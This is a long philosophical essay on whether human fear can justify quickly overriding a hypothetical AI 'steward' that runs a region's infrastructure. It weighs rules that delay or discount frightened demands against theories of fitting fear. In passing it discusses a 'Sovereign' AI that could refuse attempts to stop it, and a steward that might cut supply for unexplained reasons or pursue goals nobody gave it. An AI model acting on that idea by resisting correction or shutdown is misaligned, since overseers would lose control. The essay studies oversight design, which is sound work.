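# Can fear be the fitting response when humans move to override an AI steward?

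## What would it mean to filter panic out of human control over an AI steward?

An AI steward is a hypothetical advanced AI that a society has entrusted with running much of its affairs. The idea interests political theorists and AI safety researchers because it makes more pressing the old question of how easily people should be able to take back power they have delegated to an agent that may know better than they do. An override is a human decision to stop, suspend, reverse or dissolve what the steward does. An override filter is a rule that determines which human demands for an override take effect, and how fast. Some filters would delay or discount demands that people make in fear, on the assumption that they will judge better once they have calmed down.

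Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, formally defines something close to a steward, called a "bounded superintelligent authority". The system must far exceed any human or human institution across many areas of government. Its mandate covers a stated domain, such as monitoring catastrophic risks or checking compliance with treaties, and ordinary governments keep everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must reauthorize it at regular intervals. Rost does not propose building one. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, since otherwise the question of how to govern it hardly arises. A steward would run more of a society than Rost's version, but overriding it raises the same question.

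People who work on AI have discussed related ideas. Eric Neyman's essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sketches an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in a limited guardian role. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says it is tempting, and often sensible, to plan to align a superintelligence and then leave other problems to it, but some problems will arrive before it can help.

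The reason for limiting override is clearest for an AI that would want exactly what humanity would want on reflection. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a "Sovereign", and people could safely let it refuse any attempt to stop it. He distinguishes it from a second aim for AI design, a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog post that explains the distinction, asks why anyone would want to destroy or reprogram a Sovereign. Both pieces say that nobody should expect to build a Sovereign on the first try.

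Developers who describe their aims in public tend to favor keeping AI open to human correction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, writing on interest.co.nz, wants advanced AI that stays controllable and never has total autonomy.

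So a steward would probably come with an override, and the argument is about who may use it and how quickly. One worry is that the override could be captured. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which favours corrigible AI, concedes that the power to correct a system is also the power to turn it from broadly beneficial goals to private ones. Another worry is that people may not understand the steward's reasoning. Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. A steward that reasons in the second way will sometimes frighten people by how it does the right thing, and it may also do the wrong thing in a way that nobody can check.

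### The argument for making fear wait

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them beforehand to ignore whatever he orders while he is listening. Philosophers call this precommitment. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view of it, on which people make a cold decision now to forestall hot decisions later. A defender of an override filter can reason about a steward in the same way:

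1. Fear fades quickly.
2. People judge more reliably after their fear has faded than while it lasts.
3. Therefore an urgent demand for override should wait until the fear has faded, or should count for less than a calm demand.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The premises are about fear and the conclusion is about urgency, so the argument also requires that urgent demands come mostly from fear. It requires, too, that the harm can still be prevented after the delay. A month of calmer thought is worth little if the harm is complete on the second day. The claim about reliability is also uncertain, because people who wait learn more. If their later judgment is better, the new information may be the reason, and a rule that got it to them sooner might work as well as one that made them wait.

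The social theorist Jon Elster (2007) describes the psychology behind the argument in *Explaining Social Behavior*. He writes that emotions tend to fade quickly, so anything that keeps people from acting on them at once could be an effective remedy. Governments already rely on this when they impose waits before gun purchases, abortions, divorces and marriages, or give consumers a few days to cancel a purchase. Whether the waits improve decisions is an empirical question. Elster classes these delays as state paternalism, because the people who wait did not ask to. He finds that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counteract passion. One of his few examples is "covenant marriage", which three American states offer and fewer than 1% of marrying couples choose. It typically requires a couple to live apart for two years before divorcing, instead of the usual six months.

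His most striking case comes from a cocaine addiction centre in Denver. Doctors in treatment there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licences. If a doctor tested positive, the letter went out automatically. To back out, a doctor had to submit a notarized withdrawal and then wait two weeks. Many did submit one, but all of them changed their minds again before the two weeks were up.

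Here the wish to escape passed during the delay, as Elster's account of emotion predicts. But the case is unusually favorable to the argument for a filter. The doctors had chosen the arrangement and knew in advance which wish they wanted to resist. That wish was also a craving, which is not evidence of anything happening outside the clinic, whereas fear of a steward might be evidence of something happening in the world.

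Two other stories in Elster's book show how much this matters. Samuel Coleridge, fighting an opium habit, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the man stopped him, Coleridge announced that a "shocking emergency" had arisen and that his earlier orders no longer held. The man had good reason to ignore this, since an addict outside a druggist's shop is likely to claim an emergency. Mao Tse-tung told his staff to disregard any order he gave after taking sleeping pills. Once, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted. Mao said they did, and that the aide should hurry or there would be no time. Elster dates the beginning of Chinese-American relations to that invitation, which an aide as strict as Coleridge's guard would have blocked.

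### Why Elster changed his mind about societies

Many writers have extended the story of Ulysses from individuals to whole peoples. In 1871, John Potter Stockton called constitutions "chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Defenders of a second legislative chamber similarly argue that it gives passions time to cool. Elster was once enthusiastic about this reading of constitutions but later recanted. He objects that a majority that writes a hard-to-change rule binds the minority, and that the present generation binds later ones. People also tend to write constitutions in turbulent times, when they are gripped by passion themselves. In September 1789, the French deputy Adrien Duquesnoy wrote in his journal that a single chamber could have terrible effects in so impetuous a nation, but that the assembly was too excited ever to vote for two.

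In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his change of view to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster thinks the remark is too stark but closer to the truth than his old position. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

These doubts apply to an AI steward. People may install one out of enthusiasm, or out of fright at a crisis they hope it will end, and whatever filter they adopt will also bind residents who voted against it and children who never voted. In Spinoza's version of the story, which Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Ulysses later thanks his comrades for disobeying him. Residents would have no reason to be grateful if they had to sit through a real disaster because an earlier majority did not trust their fear.

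The complaint belongs to a wider dispute about democracy. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how government by consent can allow a constitutional convention to pre-empt the consent of later generations. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's condition for self-government, that citizens must rule their officials "in the final analysis", and not the other way round. A filter that only slows an override can meet that condition, but one with a threshold too high for any frightened majority to reach probably cannot.

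A filter could still be justified, since many good laws bind people who never agreed to them. But Ulysses consented, and he knew exactly which song he was guarding against. Without that consent and knowledge, a defender has to show that the filter sorts bad demands from good ones.

### A city cut off at night

Suppose a steward runs a region's power, water and hospital supply. The region's charter lets residents override it with two bare-majority votes held thirty days apart. Stopping it sooner requires an urgent demand, which needs a larger majority, say two-thirds. One night the steward cuts off a city without explanation. The lights go out, the pumps stop, and deliveries to the hospitals cease. Engineers and residents demand that the steward be stopped immediately.

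No human knows the reason for the cut that night. The steward may have a good one, such as isolating a contaminated reservoir or a fault that would bring down the whole grid. It may also have broken down, or be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

Filters come in three kinds, and the charter combines two of them. A uniform delay, such as the thirty days between votes, holds back every demand for the same period, however calm or frantic the people making it. Such a delay doesn't imply that frightened people judge badly, but it does the most harm when the danger moves fast.

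An urgency discount lets a demand take effect at once but gives it less weight. Twenty engineers who ask for an immediate stop might count as ten who ask for a review next month. The discount only makes sense if urgent demands are mistaken more often than calm ones.

An urgency penalty makes hasty action harder or riskier without changing how much each person's view counts. The charter does this with its two-thirds majority. Another charter might fine or dismiss people whose alarm proves false, but an engineer who expects to lose her post if she is wrong may well keep quiet about a real danger.

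*Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, lists ways people protect themselves against their own passions. They remove an option, make it more costly, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. Delay and cost correspond to the two parts of the charter. Removing the option would give the region something like Yudkowsky's Sovereign, and hiding alarming facts to keep residents calm would be like Ulysses plugging his crew's ears with wax. The discount, which gives the engineers' orders less weight, has no counterpart on the list. Ulysses told his crew to ignore his orders entirely because he had decided in advance that they would be worthless, and no one in the region can say that about the engineers' orders.

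### Fear, alarm, panic and urgency

Neither a discount nor a penalty can act on panic directly, because voting rules can take account only of what people ask for and how soon they want it. It is therefore important to distinguish fear, alarm, urgency, and panic. Fear is an emotion that a person can feel without asking for anything. Alarm is fear expressed as a demand for immediate action or review. Urgency is the demand that action come now, not the feeling behind it. Panic is fear that is out of proportion to the danger and no longer responds to evidence. A resident is alarmed if she would drop her demand on learning that the reservoir was poisoned, and panicking if she would keep shouting whatever the tests showed.

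Urgency often has sources other than fear. Elster reports that after the Second World War many Belgians wanted quick trials for collaborators because they expected the public's willingness to punish to soon give way to indifference, as it had after the previous war. Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, describes the same pattern in individuals, who may hurry to retaliate because they know their anger will wane. An engineer who can see that the hospital generators hold nine hours of fuel may ask for an immediate stop while feeling little emotion.

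Fear can also persist without urgency. Ainslie notes that people can be chronically as well as acutely fearful, which is a problem for the premise that fear fades quickly. People who have dreaded the steward for years because of rumours could still dread it after the thirty days and win both votes. The charter would then allow an override driven by slow panic while delaying the engineer with the fuel gauge. Even a demand that comes from fear may not come from panic, because the fear may be fitting (the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it) or warranted (the person's evidence justifies it).

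People may also fear losing the steward. Residents of a neighbouring town, whose hospital the steward has supplied well for years, may dread this more than the blackout. They too can make urgent demands, for example that the engineers leave the controls alone, or that the region call off the second vote and give the steward emergency powers. The charter, as described, does not restrict these demands, because it tests only demands to stop the steward.

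History gives reason to test their fear as well. Rost recounts that in an extreme emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. It appointed Cincinnatus in 458 BC, and he dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success to conditions that a steward would undermine: the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. Where such conditions weakened, as in many states during the twentieth century, emergency powers grew and outlasted the emergencies. Fear can lead people to give power away as well as take it back, and they often find it easier to give it away. If the region makes its engineers prove that their fear is proportionate and responds to evidence, it has to ask the same of the neighbouring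 town.

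## When does fear fit its object?

When the lights go out, an engineer in the city fears what the steward has done. Her fear is fitting if what she fears is in fact dangerous and her fear is roughly proportionate to the danger. Philosophers of emotion treat fittingness as separate from whether her fear helps her work, whether it is proper for someone in her position, and whether she has good grounds for it.

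The idea of fit comes from the fitting-attitude analysis of value, which holds that to think something has a value is to think a certain attitude toward it would be fitting. An admirable person, for example, is one whom it is fitting to admire. Deonna and Teroni, in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, take "fitting" to mean correct, as opposed to justified or rational. They also want the standard of correctness to come from the emotion itself. If God decreed which situations deserve anger, people could obey the decree, but they could no longer learn anything about what is offensive by thinking about anger. Similarly, a region cannot make fear of the steward unfitting by declaring the steward safe in its charter.

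Each emotion has what philosophers call a formal object, the property that the emotion presents its target as having. Anger presents its target as offensive, and grief as a loss. For fear, the usual candidate is danger. Blatter (2025) explains in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* that danger looks more useful than "the frightening" because people can define danger without mentioning fear. Saying that fear fits whatever is frightening doesn't tell anyone when to be afraid.

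Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that something is dangerous if it is likely enough and bad enough to deserve a person's full and immediate attention. On their view, being dangerous is the same as meriting fear. If they are right, the engineers cannot first measure the danger and then decide from that measurement whether to be afraid. They can measure the fuel in the hospital generators, but somebody still has to judge whether nine hours of fuel is something to fear.

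### Mistaken fear and unhelpful fear

In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is useful or moral. If a demon will torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable, it would be prudent to admire it, but the threat does not make it any more admirable. In a case Mason borrows from D'Arms and Jacobson, a recently widowed parent might do wrong by grieving as much as the loss merits, because the children would suffer, but that grief would still fit the loss.

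D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Inferring that fear is mistaken because it is unhelpful fails for the same reason. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic may drive her to escape but keeps her from surfacing safely. Her panic is unhelpful, but that does not show that she was never in danger.

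People make a related argument in politics. Ferguson recalls that William F. Buckley Jr. agreed with James Baldwin that the situation was "dastardly" and still asked him to go about his politics differently. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls this a counterproductivity critique. The critic grants that the emotion fits but argues that the harm it does should decide the matter. Ferguson says one can answer by denying that the emotion does harm, pointing to a more important goal that it serves, or asking why usefulness should outrank accuracy. All three answers are available when a council member tells the city's engineers that they may be right but are upsetting people, and the engineers' alarm may be what got the hospital's managers out of bed.

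The distinction matters for the argument that fear should wait, because that argument assumes people judge more reliably once their fear has faded. Evidence that fear is exhausting or bad for public order does not support this assumption. It might justify sending people home to sleep before a vote, but not discounting the judgment of twenty engineers because they are frightened. The steward's opponents can make the same mistake if they treat the fact that fear fills meeting halls as evidence about the steward.

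### Four frightened people

Fit also differs from warrant, which depends on a person's evidence. Blatter's example is someone who falsely believes, through no fault of their own, that they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted, because the world looks to them just as it would if they had won, but it is not fitting, because they haven't won. Fear can likewise be fitting or unfitting, and warranted or unwarranted, which gives four cases.

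| | The person's evidence justifies the fear | The person's evidence does not justify the fear |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real, and the fear is in proportion** | The steward has broken down and will not restore the supply. An engineer sees that it ignores every query and that the hospital has nine hours of fuel. She is afraid for the patients. | It is the afternoon before the cut, and everything works. A fault is already spreading through the steward. A resident is afraid of a blackout that night because of a horoscope. |
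| **There is no danger, or the fear exceeds it** | The steward has cut the supply for two hours to isolate a fault, and nobody will come to harm. The engineer sees exactly what she would see if it had broken down. She is just as afraid. | The steward has explained the two-hour cut, independent tests have confirmed the explanation, and the lights are back on. A resident who knows all this is still terrified. |

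The engineer in the left-hand column has the same evidence and the same fear in both rows. She can check whether she has read the gauge correctly, but not which row she is in, because that depends on facts about the steward that no human knows that night. If an inquiry later finds that the cut was harmless, that will show that her fear did not fit, but not that she judged badly. The man with the horoscope was right by luck, yet a rule that punished unfitting fear would spare him and punish the engineer in the bottom row.

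Only the resident in the bottom right-hand cell is panicking. A filter that slows every urgent demand slows hers, but it also slows the engineer's in both rows.

### Danger that has already happened

Blatter starts from a common definition of danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something a person values. There is nothing to fear if the harm is impossible, and sadness fits better than fear if it has already happened.

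This definition causes trouble when people fear something in the past. Suppose that a man's mother is on a ventilator in a hospital across the river. The power failed an hour ago, the phones are dead, and he does not know whether the generators started. He is afraid that she has died. Blatter, who uses a stock-market crash and a plane crash as examples, shows that four plausible claims cannot all be true of such a case:

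1. Fear fits only what is dangerous.
2. Danger is a probability of harm between zero and one.
3. Fear is warranted only if the person has good reason to think that it fits.
4. Some fear about past events is warranted.

The son knows that his mother is either alive or dead. If the generators failed and she died, the harm is complete, and if they started, it never occurred. Either way, whether it occurred is no longer a matter of chance. He can work this out, so he has no reason to think that his fear fits. By the third claim, his fear is therefore unwarranted, yet hardly anyone would say that he has no grounds for it.

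Measuring danger by degrees of belief does not solve the problem. If danger were the son's own degree of belief in the harm, practically every sincere fear would fit, including the horoscope reader's. If it were the degree of belief that his evidence supports, fit and warrant would be the same, and two of the four cells in the table would be empty.

Another response is that fear about the past is really about the future. Psyche's essay *When we fear the past we're actually still looking ahead* holds that someone who fears that their mother was on a crashed plane is also bracing for a life changed by grief. Blatter accepts this explanation for the stock market, where an investor who may already be ruined still has bills to pay. He finds it "somewhat self-centred" in the mother's case, because most people in that position fear for her.

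Blatter's own solution defines fitting fear in terms of warranted fear. Fear is warranted if a person's evidence justifies a non-trivial degree of belief in the harm. It is fitting if that degree of belief would still be justified once the person had ideal information. The son's fear is then warranted but not fitting, and he can know both without contradiction. Blatter suggests that he also feels pressure to find out. A person frightened about the past wants news, rather than the safety they would want if the harm were still to come.

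For most of the night, the paradox need not arise in the city, because the harm people fear is still to come. But the steward has already either broken down or not. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that it has. Suppose also that a breakdown would give the patients a 50% chance of dying, while a deliberate cut would do them no harm. She should then put the patients' chance of dying at 15%, even though she knows the real chance is either 50% or zero, depending on whether the steward has broken down.

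Whether fear fits therefore depends on how much information counts as ideal, which Blatter leaves open. If it includes facts about the future, no fear ever fits, since every harm would be known either to happen or not. If it includes every fact that exists somewhere at the time, residents' fear may fail to fit because of logs that only the steward can read. If it includes only what people could reasonably find out, their fear may fit even though the logs would have reassured them. This last standard seems fairer to people who have to decide without full information, and it gives a steward that is trying to keep residents calm a reason to explain itself.

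### Danger that nobody can control

People tend to be less afraid of a danger they can handle, even when they still see it as dangerous. Someone who calmly deals with a snake has to be aware that it is dangerous, or there would be nothing to deal with. From cases like this, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont (2024) concludes in *Fear beyond danger* that fear responds to more than danger, and that its formal object is the "unsafe".

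*Fear beyond danger* (CNRS, 2023), the summary of an earlier talk, divides the unsafe into two parts: how likely a person is to be harmed if she does not react appropriately, and how much control she has over the situation. Fear may fit a hiker's situation much better than a snake handler's, even if both face the same snake.

A defender of the ordinary view can reply that control already counts, because it makes the handler less likely to be bitten. In the city, the two views mostly agree, since people who cannot stop a failing steward are more likely to come to harm. The views disagree when the overall risk is equal. One town might have an erratic steward that it can switch off at once, and another a steadier steward that it cannot switch off at all, each with a 5% chance of disaster. If danger is simply a probability of harm, the same fear fits in both towns, but if fear responds to the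 unsafe, more fear fits in the town without the switch.

An override filter reduces residents' control over the steward, at least for a while. On de Vignemont's view, this makes their situation less safe, so more fear is fitting. A region that adopts a thirty-day delay because its residents are too fearful therefore gives them more reason to be afraid. A reversible pause that residents could order at once would have the opposite effect.

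Some people also have more control than others. A technician with her hand on a working switch may have little to fear, while a patient upstairs has a great deal. If people in the region trust calm people more than frightened ones, they will tend to trust those with switches, whose calm may fit their own position but not the patient's. And if the switch doesn't work, the technician's calm is mistaken in the same way as unfitting fear.

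### How likely must the harm be?

A steward that runs a region's water and power could do enormous harm, though on most days it probably won't. Whether fear fits on an ordinary day depends on how likely harm must be for fear to fit.

Fritz argues in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* that anxiety can be fitting even when the chance of harm is very small. In one of his cases, you are forced into a lottery in which your name is on one of a thousand slips of paper. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting even though the chance is only 0.1%, and Fritz thinks it would still be fitting with a hundred thousand slips. In another case, you watch from behind an unbreakable barrier as a child plays with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding her in one eye. If you felt completely calm, you would be failing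 to respond to the danger she is in.

Fritz writes about anxiety that a person's evidence supports, so his cases bear most directly on warranted fear. They also count against the idea that fear fits only when it can do some good. The philosopher Charlie Kurth, whom Fritz discusses, holds that anxiety fits only if the person has reason to assess the threat further and to reduce exposure to it. But the person behind the barrier can do nothing about the toy, and anxiety still fits.

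Fritz goes further and argues that standards of fit can require an emotion, not only permit it. An emotion can be too weak for its object as well as too strong. Someone who learns of a serious chance of massive ecological disaster, and feels only the twinge they would feel if a niece were about to stub her toe, has underreacted. It would be strange if feeling nothing were any better. Fritz accepts that people therefore violate the standards of fitting emotion constantly, since there are far more possible disasters than anyone could worry about. He thinks it is prudent to feel much less anxiety than would be fitting, because anxiety is unpleasant and most of it changes nothing.

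Some readers will take this as a reason to reject his account, and it is a lot to ask of anyone who follows the news. Fritz considers a threshold below which anxiety is permitted but not required, and says that its most plausible version would depend on both how bad and how probable the outcome is. He doesn't give a formula, but the simplest would multiply the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the steward will kill ten thousand people and an even chance that it will kill twenty both come to ten expected deaths, so on this measure they would merit equal fear. Fritz argues that any threshold low enough to include the child with the toy would still require people to be anxious about a great many things.

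If he is even roughly right, some fear of a powerful steward nearly always fits. A resident's slight unease about a machine that controls her drinking water fits even if the machine has worked perfectly for ten years. So the fact that her fear fits cannot show that anyone should stop the steward. The night of the blackout differs from an ordinary Tuesday in how much fear fits. The neighbouring town's fear of losing the steward can fit at the same time, because a shutdown might endanger its hospital.

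Fritz's argument also implies that people are most likely to commit the moralistic fallacy about residents who cannot influence the steward. These residents gain almost nothing from fearing it, so it is easy to observe, truthfully, that their fear is useless and then mistakenly infer that it is unfitting. On de Vignemont's view, their lack of control is part of what makes their fear fitting.

### Can the hurry itself be fitting?

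A defender of the filter could accept all this and object only to the engineers' haste. On this view, the steward may be dangerous and the engineers may be right to fear it, but their urge to act immediately is only an effect of fear and doesn't itself reflect how soon they need to act.

Mason's account of emotion gives a reason to disagree with the many philosophers who think that an emotion fits whenever it represents its object accurately. Mason imagines Tony, who accurately sees something as mildly dangerous, yet can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away from it. His fear is out of proportion to the danger. By contrast, Beatrice accurately sees that she has committed a grave offence but has little desire to make amends, so her guilt is too weak for what she did.

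Tony has too much of what the psychologist Nico Frijda called control precedence. Emotional motivation prepares the body for action, directs attention and interrupts whatever else a person is doing. Someone absorbed in a book stops reading when a large dog comes bounding toward her. Mason argues that control precedence can be assessed along with the rest of the emotion. A fear fits only if it represents its object accurately and if reasons of the right kind support its motivation. Reasons of the right kind are those that bear on whether the object merits fear. For example, the dog's size, aggression and closeness count in favor of fear, while its being a harmless golden retriever would count against it. In *What Is Evaluable for Fit?*, Na'aman argues that even a bodily response such as a racing heart can sometimes be fitting or unfitting.

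In the city, the hospital has nine hours of fuel left, which gives the engineer the right kind of reason to hurry, and she should let her fear interrupt dinner. Suppose instead that she fears the steward because human operators are slowly forgetting how to run the pumps, and in ten years no one will be able to. This may be the graver danger, and her fear of it is fitting, but hurry is not, because the danger gives her no reason to wake the council at midnight.

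A fine for raising a false alarm is a different sort of reason. It may lead the engineer to say nothing, but it doesn't affect how fast the fuel is running out. Like the demon's threat, an urgency penalty changes what is prudent for her but not what is fitting.

In Beatrice's case, if the engineer sees the gauge falling, understands that patients will die, and feels only a mild inclination to mention it later, her fear is unfitting because it is too slow. A rule that covers only excessive haste would not identify this problem.

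Mason's argument is limited to the motivation to become safe, and stopping the steward is only one way to act on that motivation. If the steward is also running the ventilators, stopping it may be the worst option. The engineer's urgency can be entirely fitting even if her proposal is wrong, and the council could respond to that urgency by sending a fuel truck.

### What the fading of fear shows

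Suppose the supply stays off, the hospital moves its patients out, and the region waits thirty days. By then most residents are calm. Their calm doesn't necessarily mean that their earlier fear was a mistake.

Philosophers have studied this pattern mainly in grief, anger and other emotions about the past. Grief fades even though the loss is as great as ever. In *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, Na'aman (2021) argues that whether an emotion fits at a given moment can depend on how long it has lasted. Grief may be part of a process that fittingly runs its course, so that both strong grief in the first week and mild grief years later are fitting. *The Rationality of Emotions across Time* defends the more sceptical view that emotions have to reset from time to time for purely functional reasons, and that the change often has nothing to do with fit. In *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional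 Change*, Fritz argues that both the faded and the unfaded emotion can fit the same unchanged object.

These views disagree about the later calm, but none implies that the earlier emotion was a mistake. If they apply to fear, the residents' calm on day thirty is not evidence that their fear on the first night was a mistake. On the sceptical view, their calm may not be evidence about the steward either, because their fear would have subsided anyway.

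It is less certain whether they apply to fear, since fear usually concerns something that has yet to happen. Fritz gives a reason to expect a different pattern. Suppose you learn at eight in the morning that someone you love will have dangerous surgery, and that you won't hear the result until just after midnight. It would be odd if less anxiety were fitting at midnight than at noon; if anything, more would be. Fear of the steward may be similar while the danger remains unresolved, so residents who have grown used to it may feel less fear than is fitting.

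People can become less afraid without becoming safer. Armies expose recruits to controlled danger so that they will fear it less, though the training doesn't make bullets any less dangerous. Thirty days beside a silent steward might have a similar effect. Mason makes a related observation about resentment, that ten years after a minor offence, a person may think it just as serious as before but be less upset by it. A resident on day thirty could likewise judge the steward to be as dangerous as ever but no longer feel moved to vote.

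Sometimes fear fades because people learn something. If the steward explains on day three that it was isolating a poisoned reservoir, and tests confirm this, the residents have good reason to be calm. But the vote on day thirty would look the same if they had learned nothing and had only got used to carrying water. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask what the residents have learned since the first night.

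### Would it be better not to be afraid?

The Stoics thought people should try to rid themselves of fear altogether. In *Be Not Afraid*, Paytas (2021) defends a version of this view, arguing that courage, which involves overcoming fear, is a lesser virtue than having no fear to overcome.

Paytas takes fear to be bodily arousal at a perceived danger, together with a wish to avoid the danger that would survive, at least at first, the judgment that one ought to face it. He imagines a belligerent stranger challenging the retired boxing champion Lennox Lewis to a fight outside a pub. Lewis's pulse quickens and he wants to leave. Paytas says that this may not be fear, because Lewis may simply think the fight pointless. If his wish to leave would vanish at once when he came to believe that he ought to fight, he was not afraid.

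Defined this way, fear has faults. It makes people less reliable, because they may fail to overcome it when they should. It sets motivation against judgment, which Paytas thinks is bad in itself. He also thinks it shows that a person cares too much about their own safety compared with justice or the good of their community.

Paytas also considers the reply that fear is sometimes fitting. He grants that fear can be accurate but denies that this is enough to make it good. Envy of a colleague's promotion may be accurate too, since the promotion is desirable, but a better person would be happy for her. And people can perceive danger accurately without fear. His view is consistent with what D'Arms and Jacobson say about fit, because he claims that even fitting fear is a defect of character. Anyone who concluded from his argument that frightened people are wrong about the danger would commit the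 moralistic fallacy.

Paytas's argument also does little to help the defender of a filter. A perfectly fearless engineer who saw the fuel gauge would still want the supply restored before the generators stopped. She would file the same urgent demand, and the charter would require the same two-thirds majority. Paytas does have a point about the control room. If somebody has to enter a flooding station and work the pumps by hand, the region would do well to send a person whose wish to run away disappears once she sees that she should stay.

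In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given people power over generations who do not yet exist, but that people fear for themselves and those close to them and not for distant descendants. He therefore held that people have a duty to seek fear out, "by an effort of reason and imagination", and to let it guide them. He called this a "heuristics of fear" and thought it an extremely useful starting point for ethics, though not the final word.

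Ferguson reads Jonas's duty to feel fear as a duty to imagine what may happen to future people, vividly enough to be affected by it, and then to revise one's feelings accordingly. People can do this deliberately, although they cannot be afraid on command. Ferguson finds support in Aristotle, who thought that fear arises from imagining a future evil as close at hand, and that people can sometimes call up such images at will. Jonas also believed that fear of environmental ruin is fitting, useful and a mark of good character, but on this reading the duty is a further demand.

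Paytas and Jonas disagree less than it seems. Paytas restricts his argument to people who perceive threats to themselves, and thinks concern for others may be a separate state. Jonas wanted what he called an "unselfish fear". A resident could train herself not to fear for her own safety and still be afraid for children who will grow up under the steward. But they do disagree about whether feeling or judgment should come first. Paytas wants motivation to follow immediately from judgment, while Jonas valued a revulsion that comes before knowledge, because he thought people who waited for knowledge would not be moved in time.

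For an AI steward, Jonas's worry is that people may not feel fear when they should. They may slowly lose their skill at running the pumps without ever becoming frightened enough to make a demand, urgent or calm, and no filter can correct for a demand that nobody makes. Imagination might supply the missing fear. But people can also imagine danger where there is none, and Ferguson notes that telling others what they ought to fear pressures them to share a group's feelings. The neighbouring town's leaders could ask residents to picture their hospital in ruins if anyone interferes with the steward. Whether the residents' fear is warranted depends on what they know about the hospital, such as whether it can run without the steward and for how long, and not on how vividly they picture the ruins.

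## Can being afraid be a reason to believe there is danger?

Evidence can justify fear, but it is harder to say whether fear can itself justify a belief. Suppose that some weeks before the blackout, an engineer on the evening shift becomes afraid of the steward, though every reading on her screen is within its limits. When a colleague asks what is wrong, she says that she doesn't know, but that someone should take the pumps off the steward's control tonight. If fear only ever reacts to evidence a person already has, she should find that evidence or go back to work. But if fear is a way of detecting danger, her fear is itself something to report.

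### Fear as a kind of perception

On the perceptual theory of emotion, to fear a dog is to experience it as dangerous, much as to see a poppy is to experience it as having a color. The philosopher Christine Tappolet, one of the theory's best-known defenders, argues for it in *Emotion and Perception* (2016), mainly by analogy with the senses. Fear has a characteristic feel, as seeing blue does. People can't decide to be afraid any more than they can decide to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause fear, and fear can represent them correctly or incorrectly. It also comes in degrees that can match the degree of danger, so intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. And people don't infer their fear from premises, even when they could supply some.

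Tappolet holds that fear represents danger non-conceptually, which means that a person can represent something as dangerous without applying the concept of danger. She rejects the older theory that emotions are judgments, on which to fear the dog is to judge that it is dangerous, because babies and animals feel fear but probably have no concept of danger. Just as people see more shades of color than they have concepts for, the engineer might register a danger in the steward's behavior before she can describe it.

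Tappolet claims only that being afraid of something makes the belief that it is dangerous prima facie justified, meaning justified unless something else the person knows counts against it. Someone who sees a wall that looks red is justified in believing it is red until she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Likewise, the engineer who fears the steward is justified in believing it is dangerous until she learns something that counts against that belief. The normal readings on her screen might count against it, but only if whoever set the limits had this sort of fault in mind.

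Fear also differs from sight in having no sense organ and in needing a cognitive basis: the person must first see, hear, remember or imagine the thing she fears. Tappolet replies that proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, has no proper organ either. She uses "perception" broadly, to mean awareness of things and their qualities, and doesn't mind if others prefer "quasi-perception".

A difference that matters more to the engineer is that moods, plans and desires affect what people fear. Someone may fear rain, for example, only because she is planning a hike. A bad night's sleep doesn't much change how a gauge looks to the engineer, but it may change how frightening the steward seems.

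### Fear of flying

A passenger knows that her flight is extremely safe but is terrified anyway. Her fear is recalcitrant, meaning that it persists even though she judges that there is no danger. If fear were a judgment that there is danger, she would be contradicting herself, but she doesn't seem as confused as someone who asserts that the plane is dangerous and that it isn't.

Tappolet compares such cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, the passenger's fear continues to present the plane as dangerous despite what she knows about air safety. Her fear gives her little or no reason to believe the plane is dangerous, because that knowledge defeats it.

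Tappolet points out that when fear and judgment conflict, the judgment may be the mistake, although the comparison suggests that it is always the fear. Someone walking down a street at night may judge that there is nothing to fear, yet feel afraid and be in danger. So recalcitrant fear need not be panic, since it only has to conflict with the person's own judgment.

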